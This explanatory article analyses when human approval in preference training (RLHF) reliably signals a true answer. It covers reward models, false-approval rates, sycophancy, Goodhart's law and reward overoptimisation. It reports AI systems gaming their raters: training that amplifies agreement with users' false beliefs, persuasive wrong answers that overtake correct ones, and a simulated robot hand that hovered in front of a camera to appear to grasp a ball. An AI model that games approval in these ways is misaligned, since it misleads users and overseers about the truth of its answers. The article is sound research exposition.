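# When human approval is a reliable sign that an AI's answer is true

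## How human approval becomes a training signal

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent but not very good at answering questions, because the text it imitates contains mistakes, jokes and half-finished arguments as well as answers. Developers therefore add a second phase, in which people judge the model's answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they favoured. This phase is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or, more plainly, preference training.

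Raters are people who judge a model's answers. They approve an answer when they judge it to be right or better than another answer. An answer is correct if it is true or does what the user asked, whatever any rater thinks of it. On many questions, approval and correctness coincide so often that the difference hardly matters. Most adults, for example, will notice the mistake if a model puts Paris in Spain. On other questions, a rater can approve a false answer in good faith, and training then rewards the model for it.

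### From a ranking to a reward

The standard example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Then, for each of some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine thirty-six, so a modest amount of reading yields a lot of data.

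Next comes the reward model, a second neural network whose job is to predict the contractors' choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. To turn such numbers into predictions, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on the method, calls the backbone of reward modelling:

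P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives A a 73 per cent chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible, but the formula has no term for whether A is true.

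In the last step the language model answers another set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. In outline, the algorithm maximises

score − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start)

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and β sets its weight. Ouyang and colleagues included it because a model trained too hard on an imperfect score can get higher scores while giving worse answers. The reward model replaces the human raters throughout this stage, so nobody reads the answers. Companies also tend to repeat the process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes production teams that keep revising their preference data and reward models as the language model changes.

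### Where truth gets in

An answer's truth can affect this process only through the rater. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to consider truthfulness among other qualities, using written instructions and their own judgment. During training, helpfulness to the user took priority when these aims conflicted, but for the final evaluation the team asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Including truthfulness in the ratings still seems to have helped. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. However, those figures also came from contractors, who marked which answers contained invented information.

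Approval can first diverge from truth when a rater judges an answer, because the rater may not know enough, may not have time to look something up, or may simply like the way the answer reads. When raters compare answers, one is chosen even if all of them are wrong. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only better than the others shown, not correct in any absolute sense.

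Information is lost a second time when the rater's choices are used to train the reward model. The model's single score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, and the model can predict many choices without learning how truth affected them. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by contractors whose data they had trained on and 69.6 per cent of choices by other contractors, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

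Those figures should be compared with how often the contractors agreed with each other, which was only 72.6 per cent of the time. A reward model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor did, so a fair part of its error probably reflects disagreement among the raters. This kind of error is less harmful than a mistake most raters share. A model that learns from many raters can average out mistakes that differ from one person to the next, but not a shared one, because nothing in the data distinguishes it from what raters want.

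### Two rates for one rater

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 70 are correct, and a rater marks each one as right or wrong.

| | Rater approves | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The true approval rate is the share of correct answers that the rater approves, here 63 of 70, or 90 per cent. The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater approves, here 12 of 30, or 40 per cent. Statisticians call these the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Both are needed because a rater who approved all 100 answers would still judge 70 of them correctly, but would have a false approval rate of 100 per cent. When the two rates are equal, approval gives no information about whether an answer is correct.

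In the table, 63 of the 75 approved answers are correct, or 84 per cent. Now suppose the same rater judges answers to 100 harder questions, of which the model gets only 20 right. If the rater still approves 90 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, 18 correct answers and 32 wrong ones are approved. An approved answer is then more likely to be wrong than right.

Calculating either rate requires knowing which answers are correct. In ordinary preference training, nobody has a full list of correct answers, and a developer who had one would have little need for raters.

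### Why agreement is not accuracy

Developers can always measure whether raters agree. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on data quality and interviewed ten people from annotation teams. They object to the common habit of treating agreement as the main sign of quality. Agreement bears on reliability, which is whether a measurement comes out the same when repeated. It doesn't establish validity, which is whether the measurement is right, because raters can agree while misreading an instruction in the same way or sharing a false assumption. In *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022) gave the same warning and described a common remedy, which is to check whether a sample of the agreed labels is what the task called for.

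How often raters agree can be very different from how often they are right. Suppose two raters each judge whether 100 answers are correct, and each misjudges 20. If they misjudge the same 20, they agree on all 100. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on about 68, including 64 where both are right and 4 where both are wrong. Both pairs are equally accurate, but the pair that makes the same mistakes looks far better. Adding a third, equally accurate rater and taking the majority verdict raises accuracy to about 90 per cent if the mistakes are independent, but accuracy stays at 80 per cent if all three raters make the same mistakes.

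The same reasoning applies to InstructGPT's 72.6 per cent agreement rate, even if we generously assume that one answer in every pair really was better. When two contractors disagreed, exactly one of them was right, which contributes 13.7 points to their average accuracy. When they agreed, they could both have been right every time or never. The agreement rate is therefore compatible with an average accuracy anywhere from about 14 to about 86 per cent. An accuracy near the bottom of that range is implausible, but ruling it out requires other evidence, such as evidence that the contractors could answer the questions themselves.

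Replacing people with a model does not remove the problem. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, cites an experiment in which worked examples raised GPT-4's consistency as a judge from 65 to 77.5 per cent. The experimenters cautioned that a consistent judge might be repeating the same mistakes.

### Producing an answer and checking one

Preference training rests on the hopeful observation that people can judge work they could not have done. Lambert says one of the main intuitions for why comparisons work so well is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, Wei calls the wider pattern asymmetry of verification. One of his examples is sudoku, where solving a grid takes much longer than checking a completed one.

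Factorisation is one of the clearest examples of a problem whose answers are easier to check than to find. Someone looking for the two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 could try the prime numbers in order, but would fail twenty-two times before reaching 83. Checking the answer "83 and 97" takes one multiplication. The gap becomes enormous with numbers hundreds of digits long, and RSA encryption relies on it. According to *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), checking takes a split second and finding the solution "is practically impossible". The false approval rate is close to zero for any rater who can multiply, no matter how clever the solver is or how little else the rater knows.

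Unlike a factorization, which a rater can check by multiplying the factors, a medical diagnosis is about as hard to check as it is to make. Say a patient has a fever, a rash and sore joints, and the model names a disease. To check the answer, a rater has to consider the same symptoms, think of the other diseases that could cause them and weigh the possibilities, which amounts to making a diagnosis. A rater who couldn't do that is poorly placed to check the model's answer. Huyen notes that developers have traditionally deemed a diagnostic model effective when its recommendations match those of experienced doctors. That test also measures agreement, so it has the same limits.

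Many tasks are only partly easy to judge. Huyen observes that a rater can spot a gibberish book summary at once but may have to read the book to judge a coherent one. This complicates the claim that judging an answer is easier than producing one. A rater can quickly and sincerely say which of two diagnoses is clearer, better organised or more reassuring, but deciding which is true may be as hard as diagnosing the patient.

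### Who does the checking now

Developers have used programs instead of raters to issue the reward where answers are easy to check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that comes with tests. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, credit this approach with much of the recent improvement in reasoning, but say it does not carry over easily to work whose quality nobody can check directly. For such work, feedback from people or other models is still the main method.

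A single model may get rewards of every kind. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports training an open model with fixed rules for logic, code and instruction-following, and with a model as checker for science and mathematics. Fixed rules do badly when a correct answer can be written in many ways, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates with proofs. For open-ended requests, the rewards came from a reward model trained on preference pairs. For research reports, a model judge marks each criterion on a list as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

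Criteria lists of this sort are becoming more common. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds them in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but warns that companies often document the practice only in part. According to Lambert, the share of preference data that comes from people rather than other models is unknown for the latest models. A model judge is cheaper than a person, but it may pass on its own biases, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes.

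Human judgment therefore matters most where no program can settle the question, and its accuracy there depends on four conditions. The first is the rater's expertise. In the diagnosis example, a rheumatologist will catch errors that a medical student won't. The second is the time, tools and skill needed to check the answer. A blood test might settle the diagnosis, if the rater can order one and wait a day for the result. The third is how difficult the question is for that particular rater. A case that is routine for the specialist may be hopeless for the student, and judging gets harder for the student as the model's lead over them widens. The fourth is outcome feedback, which means learning afterwards whether the approved answer was right. A doctor who sees the patient again in a month may find out that the first guess was wrong and judge the next case differently, but a contractor who ranks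 answers goes on to the next prompt, and the three steps of preference training include no way for the contractor to learn whether the approved answer was right.

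## How closely approval must follow truth

How accurate a rater has to be depends on what the verdict is for. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient on the basis of one approved diagnosis needs approved answers to be correct nearly all the time. A developer training a model on thousands of verdicts can tolerate many wrong ones, as long as training the model to win approval also makes its answers true more often. A rater may be good enough for either one and useless to the other.

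### Acting on one approved answer

Let p be the share of a model's answers that are correct before anyone judges them, T the rater's true approval rate and F the false approval rate. A share pT of all answers is then both correct and approved, and a share (1 − p)F is wrong and approved. Bayes' rule amounts to a division:

share of approved answers that are correct = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

The same rule is easier to use with odds. Before the verdict, the odds that an answer is correct are p to (1 − p), and approval multiplies them by T/F. For the rater in the earlier table, that factor is 0.90/0.40, or 2.25. On the first set of questions, 84 per cent of approved answers were correct, but on the harder ones only 36 per cent were, because the starting odds were lower.

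Whether 84 per cent is enough depends on the stakes. If treating the wrong disease does 19 times as much harm as treating the right one does good, acting on approval is worthwhile only when more than 95 per cent of approved diagnoses are correct, which means odds of 19 to 1. To reach that threshold, a rater who approves 90 per cent of correct answers can approve at most 11 per cent of wrong ones if the model is right 70 per cent of the time, and about 1.2 per cent if it is right 20 per cent of the time. Almost all the room for improvement lies in reducing false approvals. Raising T from 90 to 100 per cent multiplies the odds that an approved diagnosis is correct by 1.1, while cutting F from 40 to 4 per cent multiplies them by ten.

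Generating more answers doesn't get round this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that draws N answers to a question, has an imperfect checker accept or reject each one, and submits one of the accepted answers at random. If s is the chance that the checker accepts any given answer, the chance of submitting a correct one is

(share of approved answers that are correct) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

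As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, but the first doesn't change. On the harder questions, where the model is right 20 per cent of the time and s is 50 per cent, one draw succeeds 18 per cent of the time, two draws 27 per cent, and ten draws almost 36 per cent, which is the ceiling. A perfect checker would reach 89 per cent with ten draws.

Extra attempts can even be counterproductive if wrong submissions do damage. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models the case where Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, writes programs until one passes a set of tests. The best number of attempts was three or fewer, even not counting the computing used. One reason is that programs for easy problems tend to pass early, so later attempts go mostly to problems the model can hardly solve, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

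### Training for more approval

The developer's standard is about the direction of change. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study an idealised version of preference training in which the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(probability at the start) × exp(β × reward)

This is the exact solution to the problem of maximising reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and real training algorithms only approximate it. In the formula for InstructGPT, β was the weight on the penalty, but here it is the inverse of that weight, so a larger β means more optimisation pressure.

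When β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward. Write r for an answer's reward and r̄ for the average reward of the starting model's answers. Once the probabilities add up to one again, each answer's probability has changed by a factor of about 1 + β(r − r̄), so answers with above-average rewards become more common and the rest become rarer. Now let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Adding up the changes over the correct answers gives

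change in accuracy ≈ β × average of c(r − r̄) = β × Cov(c, r)

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when correct answers tend to have above-average rewards. Because c is only ever 0 or 1, the expression simplifies. If r₁ is the mean reward of correct answers and r₀ that of wrong ones, then r̄ is p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀. Correct answers therefore beat the average by (1 − p)(r₁ − r₀), and since they make up a share p of all answers,

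Cov(c, r) = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

If the reward is the chance that a rater approves, the gap r₁ − r₀ equals T − F. Mild training then raises accuracy whenever raters approve correct answers even slightly more often than wrong ones. This condition is far weaker than the doctor's. On the harder questions, the rater with rates of 90 and 40 per cent approved more wrong answers than correct ones, yet training on those verdicts would improve the model. The factor p(1 − p) affects only how fast accuracy rises. It is largest when the model is right half the time, and zero when the model never gives a correct answer, because the reward then has no correct answers to make more common.

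A rater can also meet the doctor's standard but fail the developer's. Suppose a model is right 98 per cent of the time, but its wrong answers read better, so raters approve 85 per cent of the wrong answers and 80 per cent of the correct ones. About 98 per cent of approved answers are correct, but only because the model is so rarely wrong, and training it for approval would make it worse.

The gap must also exist among answers to the same question, because preference training shifts probability between answers to one prompt. A model might get an easy question right 90 per cent of the time and a hard one right 10 per cent of the time. A rater could approve 90 per cent of the answers to the easy question and 10 per cent of the answers to the hard one without reading any of them. Across both questions, this rater approves 82 per cent of true answers and 18 per cent of false ones, which looks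 excellent. Within each question, however, the rater approves true and false answers at the same rate, so training on these approvals would not make true answers more likely.

### Agreement with a user's false belief

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia developed this mathematics to explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. Their variable is 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it, and the formula is otherwise the same. Mild training makes agreement more common if agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. Because of the p(1 − p) factor, mild training can increase agreement only slightly in a model that almost never endorses the false belief.

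To see how often the condition holds, the team took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think the answer is yes but aren't sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to correct the user, and publicly available reward models scored them all. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

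Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of selecting answers by score. They drew several answers from a different model and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, agreement rose on the prompts where the earlier gap favoured it and fell on the others, as the formula predicts. The 30 to 40 per cent figure is less certain than the direction of the effect, because the two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different verdicts, and the reward models may have scored the agreeing answers higher for their encouraging tone.

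A reward model trained on comparisons can give a lower average reward to the kind of answer that raters usually prefer. Suppose 90 per cent of agreeing answers each have a 60 per cent chance of beating a correcting answer, while the other 10 per cent are so fawning that they win only 1 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 per cent of comparisons. But Bradley–Terry scores follow the log-odds of winning, which are +0.41 for the ordinary agreeing answers and −4.60 for the fawning ones. The average is slightly below zero, so the reward favours correction even though raters mostly preferred agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any rate of preference short of 100 per cent. Correct answers can likewise get a lower average reward if they usually win but 10 per cent of them read so badly that they almost always lose. A developer who knows only that raters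 usually prefer the correct answer therefore can't be sure that the mean reward gap between correct and incorrect answers is positive.

### A rise followed by a fall

Even a large positive covariance guarantees an improvement only at the start of training. For example, a model's answers to a question might come in three types. Raters approve the 50 per cent that are correct with probability 0.90, the 49 per cent that are plainly wrong with probability 0.20, and the 1 per cent that are wrong but persuasive with probability 0.98. The reward is the approval probability, and the trained model weights each answer by exp(β × approval).

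| β | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 55.8% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 32.3% | 1.4% | 67.5% |
| 5 | 94.4% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 0.1% | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| 20 | 91.0% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 90.7% |
| 50 | 47.8% | 0.0% | 52.2% | 94.2% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 0.0% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

At the start, the rater looks very good. Correct answers have a mean approval of 0.90 and wrong ones 0.216, so the covariance is 0.25 × 0.684, or about 0.17. Training first removes the plainly wrong answers, and accuracy peaks at 96 per cent near β = 8. By then most of the remaining wrong answers are persuasive ones. Their approval is only slightly higher than that of correct answers, 0.98 against 0.90, but exponential weighting magnifies the difference. At β = 50 it multiplies their relative weight by exp(50 × 0.08), or about 55, which is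 enough to turn 1 per cent of the answers at the start into a majority.

In this example, the false approval rate climbs from 22 per cent to 98 per cent because the mix of wrong answers changes, while the rater's habits stay the same. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, the slope of the curve at any β is the covariance under the model at that β. Measuring the covariance on the starting model's answers therefore gives the slope only at β = 0. Their appendix gives the opposite case, in which rare, very highly rewarded corrections reverse an early rise in sycophancy.

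The numbers are similar if a developer skips training and keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. Accuracy reaches about 93 per cent at N = 6 but falls back to 50 per cent at N = 69, because a batch that large has an even chance of containing at least one persuasive wrong answer. Average approval keeps rising as N grows, so the developer could not tell from the rewards that accuracy was falling. Experiments on summaries have measured curves with this shape.

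### The forms of Goodhart's law

The example is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turned the saying into mathematics by writing

M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ is the error. They keep only the items with the highest values of M and ask how well M and G still correlate among those that remain. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, reuse some of the names but look mainly at what happens to the goal itself as selection gets stricter.

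| Form | 2024 definition: correlation of M and G among the top items | 2025 definition |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Correlation stays positive and the expected goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Not distinguished from weak | Correlation falls to zero, but the expected goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Falls to about zero, so further selection is useless | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
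| Strong | Becomes negative, so further selection is harmful | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

The three-type example shows the strong form under both definitions. Among answers with an approval of 0.90 or more, selecting for higher approval favours the wrong ones, and accuracy falls towards zero. A small change in the probability that raters approve the persuasive answers would alter this outcome. At 0.90, the same as for correct answers, accuracy would level off at 98 per cent, which is the weak form under the 2025 definition. At 0.85, accuracy would climb towards 100 per cent.

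When M and G are scores with no fixed upper limit, a very high score may mean that the answer is excellent or that the scorer badly misjudged it. Which is more likely depends largely on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. With a light tail, as in a normal distribution, huge errors are so rare that a very high score usually reflects some real quality along with some luck. With a heavy tail, as in a power law, doubling the size of an error reduces its frequency only by a fixed factor. An extreme score is then most likely the result of one huge error, and the answer may be no better than average.

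El-Mhamdi and Hoang work this out for several distributions, assuming that the error is independent of the goal. If both are normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among top items shrinks to zero extremely slowly. If the goal is bounded and the error exponential, the goal improves for a while and then stops. If the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, the goal improves and then falls back to the level it would have with no selection. For errors with thick tails, they also give a rough limit on how selective to be. If measure and goal correlate at 0.9, keeping less than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and keeping only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

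Penalizing a model for drifting from its starting point doesn't remove the dependence on tails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with light-tailed, independent errors, true value can grow without limit as developers relax the penalty. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward by very occasionally producing an answer with an extremely high score, while barely departing from the starting model and giving answers no more valuable than before. Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models for heavy tails and mostly found light ones. A direct search for high-scoring strings of text also found no scores extreme enough to exploit in this way. They add that bounding the reward rules out this failure.

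Accuracy still collapses in the three-type example even though approval probabilities are bounded and cannot exceed 1. The example violates the other assumption, independence. The error, approval minus correctness, is −0.10 for correct answers, +0.20 for plainly wrong ones and +0.98 for persuasive ones, so it depends almost entirely on the type of answer. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails for real reward models too.

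Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption and get two very different results. If goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome is benign however strongly the two are related. The expected goal among items with M above a high threshold m is then approximately

m × Cov(G, M) / Var(M)

where Var(M) is the variance of the measure. In this setting the developer's first-order condition is all that anyone needs, because a covariance that is positive at the start keeps paying off at every level of selection. Their other case pairs an exponentially distributed goal with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. There the strong form holds and the goal sinks to its minimum. It sinks faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent case would lead one to expect. Knowing the tail is therefore not enough,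 and a developer also needs to know which answers attract the big errors.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue from this mathematics that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under heavy optimisation, that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and that optimisation therefore needs a firm limit. Their claim about the turning point is convincing. In the three-type example, a developer who audits 100 answers from the starting model has a 37 per cent chance of drawing no persuasive wrong answer, and may not recognise one that does turn up. Their claim about the default is much less convincing. The theorems prove that harmful combinations of goal and error exist, but not that they are typical, and the tails that Kwa and colleagues measured were mostly light. A developer who can establish the truth by some slower method can also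 watch for the turning point by checking samples as training proceeds.

### Whether rater error averages out

Some researchers expect rater error to do little lasting damage because neural networks can learn well even when many labels are wrong. In one experiment, networks learned to recognise handwritten digits even with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label was still slightly more common than any particular wrong one. If raters' mistakes follow the same pattern, more data should cancel them out.

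*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives this optimism a formal basis. It analyses a reinforcement-learning method in which a checker marks each answer right or wrong. For each question, the analysis uses a single rate T at which the checker approves correct answers and a single rate F at which it approves wrong ones. If T − F is positive, accuracy rises towards 100 per cent, and if it is negative, accuracy falls towards zero. Noise that leaves the sign unchanged affects only the speed. With a perfect checker, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, compared with 1/t for a checker that sometimes rejects correct answers. When the team trained a small language model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of T − F, as predicted.

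Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, argued in a 2022 list of dangers that raters' mistakes are regular and predictable rather than random. A model that learns from their feedback will therefore learn the mistakes too, because predicting approval accurately includes predicting when people will be mistaken. He argued that if a powerful system maximised approval perfectly, the result would be fatal. In a harmless example from a 2017 OpenAI experiment, raters judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it appeared to be holding the ball.

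The dispute depends on whether every wrong answer to a question has the same chance of approval. Rad and colleagues assume that it does. Training can then change how many wrong answers there are but can't make them more convincing, so T − F keeps its sign. Yudkowsky assumes that the chance depends on features of the answer that a model can learn to produce. Averaging over many raters removes only the mistakes they don't share. It doesn't change each answer's expected approval, which is what training selects for. Rad and colleagues allow that T and F may drift as the model changes, in which case their equation, like the covariance rule, gives only the direction of learning at that moment.

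Systematic error in the raters isn't enough to prove Yudkowsky right. The persuasive answers in the example did lasting damage only because raters preferred them to correct ones. At an approval of 0.85 they would have disappeared, even though they would still have fooled raters most of the time. The harm also depends on how strongly training pushes the model towards approval. At β = 5 the model was right 94 per cent of the time, although the raters had the same flaw. Yudkowsky's argument concerns perfect maximisation, and how close real training comes to that is an empirical question. Whether a model trained this way would represent the truth or the raters' opinion of it is also an empirical question, and it can't be answered from the approval figures.

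Experiments on automatic checkers suggest that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites two sets of experiments. In work by Plesner and colleagues, training suffered little when up to 15 per cent of verdicts were randomly wrong. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, systematic false approvals had effects ranging from a disappointing plateau to collapse.

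Zhang studied errors that nobody had planted. Test suites for programming tasks often pass the same wrong program every time, which makes these errors as persistent as possible. Zhang trained a small code-writing model twice on the same 250 tasks, once with the original tests (about three per task) and once with a larger set (about a hundred per task). Nearly half of the original tests' false approvals went to code with real bugs. Yet after 400 training steps, the model trained with the larger set scored only 0.2 percentage points higher on new tasks, and the share of false approvals had not grown.

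The three-type example suggests that this result supports optimism only in a narrow case. A test suite can only pass or fail a program, so a wrong program that passes gets the same score as a correct one. This corresponds to the case where persuasive wrong answers get the same approval as correct ones, and accuracy levels off instead of collapsing. Zhang also makes no claim about larger models or longer training. Unlike a test suite, human raters can prefer a wrong answer because they find it clearer, more confident or more agreeable than the right one. A developer who wants to know how far to trust them therefore has to find out how highly they rate the most persuasive wrong answers, since an average over all wrong answers hides those ratings.

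## Summaries rated with the source text in view

Raters have the best chance of catching a persuasive wrong answer when everything they need to check it is on the screen. This is nearly the case when they rate summaries of short texts. A summary of a few dozen words makes only a handful of claims, and a rater can check each one by rereading the source, without outside knowledge or special tools. To count as correct, a summary only has to match the text, so a faithful summary of a false story is still accurate.

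### Trained raters and Reddit posts

The best-known test of this case is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The OpenAI team trained two GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts, about two thirds of them on relationships, using essentially the procedure that later produced InstructGPT. Posts were at most 512 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or roughly 400 words, and summaries were fewer than 48 tokens.

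Raters in an earlier project had liked summaries that the researchers thought poor, so this time the team supervised raters closely. New raters were paid to practice on a shared set of comparisons, and for some they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. Before reading a post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which helped them notice ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They could ask about hard cases in a chat room or during office hours.

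On summaries from one of the starting models, raters chose the same summary as a researcher 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95 per cent. That suggests one summary in most pairs was better and careful readers could identify it, although colleagues may also agree out of politeness.

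The training raised raters' approval. They preferred the smaller trained model's summaries to the posters' own 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. Even after a correction for length, they preferred the larger trained model's longer summaries about 65 per cent of the time.

These wins were for overall quality, and accuracy was only one part of that. The instructions listed the qualities of a good summary roughly in order of importance, with accuracy third, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear. In one difficult case, the post was about a woman planning her wedding who feared she would cry while trying on dresses. One summary wrongly described her as unsure whether to try them on at all, and the other was accurate but left out most of her situation. Four of seven raters chose the inaccurate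 summary.

The reward model did learn to favour accuracy, though. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97 per cent of the time. A smaller one also learned to favour a misplaced question. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, it usually scored a summary higher with "What should I do?" added to the end, even though posters there aren't asking for advice.

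### When more training made the summaries worse

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize against a reward model by training a series of models against an early version of it, with different penalties for diverging from the starting model. Raters then compared these models' summaries with summaries written by people.

Researchers usually measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm in InstructGPT's penalty term, which is the log of the ratio of an answer's probability now to its probability at the start. KL is zero for an unchanged model and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Keeping the highest-scoring of N answers gives a KL of log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.2 nats for 8 answers and 5.2 for 512.

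Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the raters' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, until higher scores went with worse summaries. The team's two final models, trained against a later reward model, had drifted 14 and 18 nats and still beat the human summaries. At 250 nats the output was close to gibberish. For a tenant's post about a broken fridge, the model wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", and it used much the same phrases to summarize unrelated posts.

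Anyone can see what is wrong with that sentence without training. The reward model had learned from ordinary summaries, so its scores were useless for very unusual ones, but the human raters it was meant to imitate could still tell good summaries from bad. In this task, then, the raters could do the spot checks needed to find the turning point.

### The fitted curves

Tracing such a curve precisely takes more human verdicts than most teams can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a model in place of the raters. A reward model from the InstructGPT project, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), served as the "gold" judge. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. The team then optimised a language model against each small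 reward model and recorded what happened to the gold score. Two formulas fitted the results:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, in standard deviations, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises with d, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. Each method has its own α and β. The curves bend because, as explained earlier, rare answers that the optimised score overrates become common as optimisation increases.

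The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β, and returns to zero at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 standard deviations at a KL of 6.25 nats and falls to zero at 25 nats. Halving β doubles the peak gain and moves the peak to 25 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL.

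Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. They also found that larger reward models had a smaller β. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. More data helped after that, but Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for its effect, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning formula also fit methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts used as the true score.

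Gao and colleagues also worked out what a developer might gain by collecting fresh verdicts along the way. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term, βd log k, is the benefit of going back to the judge. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that distances add across stages. It must fail for very large k, because the predicted gain grows without limit.

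All of these curves show how far a copy of a judge departs from the judge. In the 2022 experiments, the "true" score came from a gold model, so if that model gave a high score to a persuasive falsehood, the curve recorded an improvement. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that their set-up cannot capture the harm done when raters choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

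### One rater's score and everyone else's

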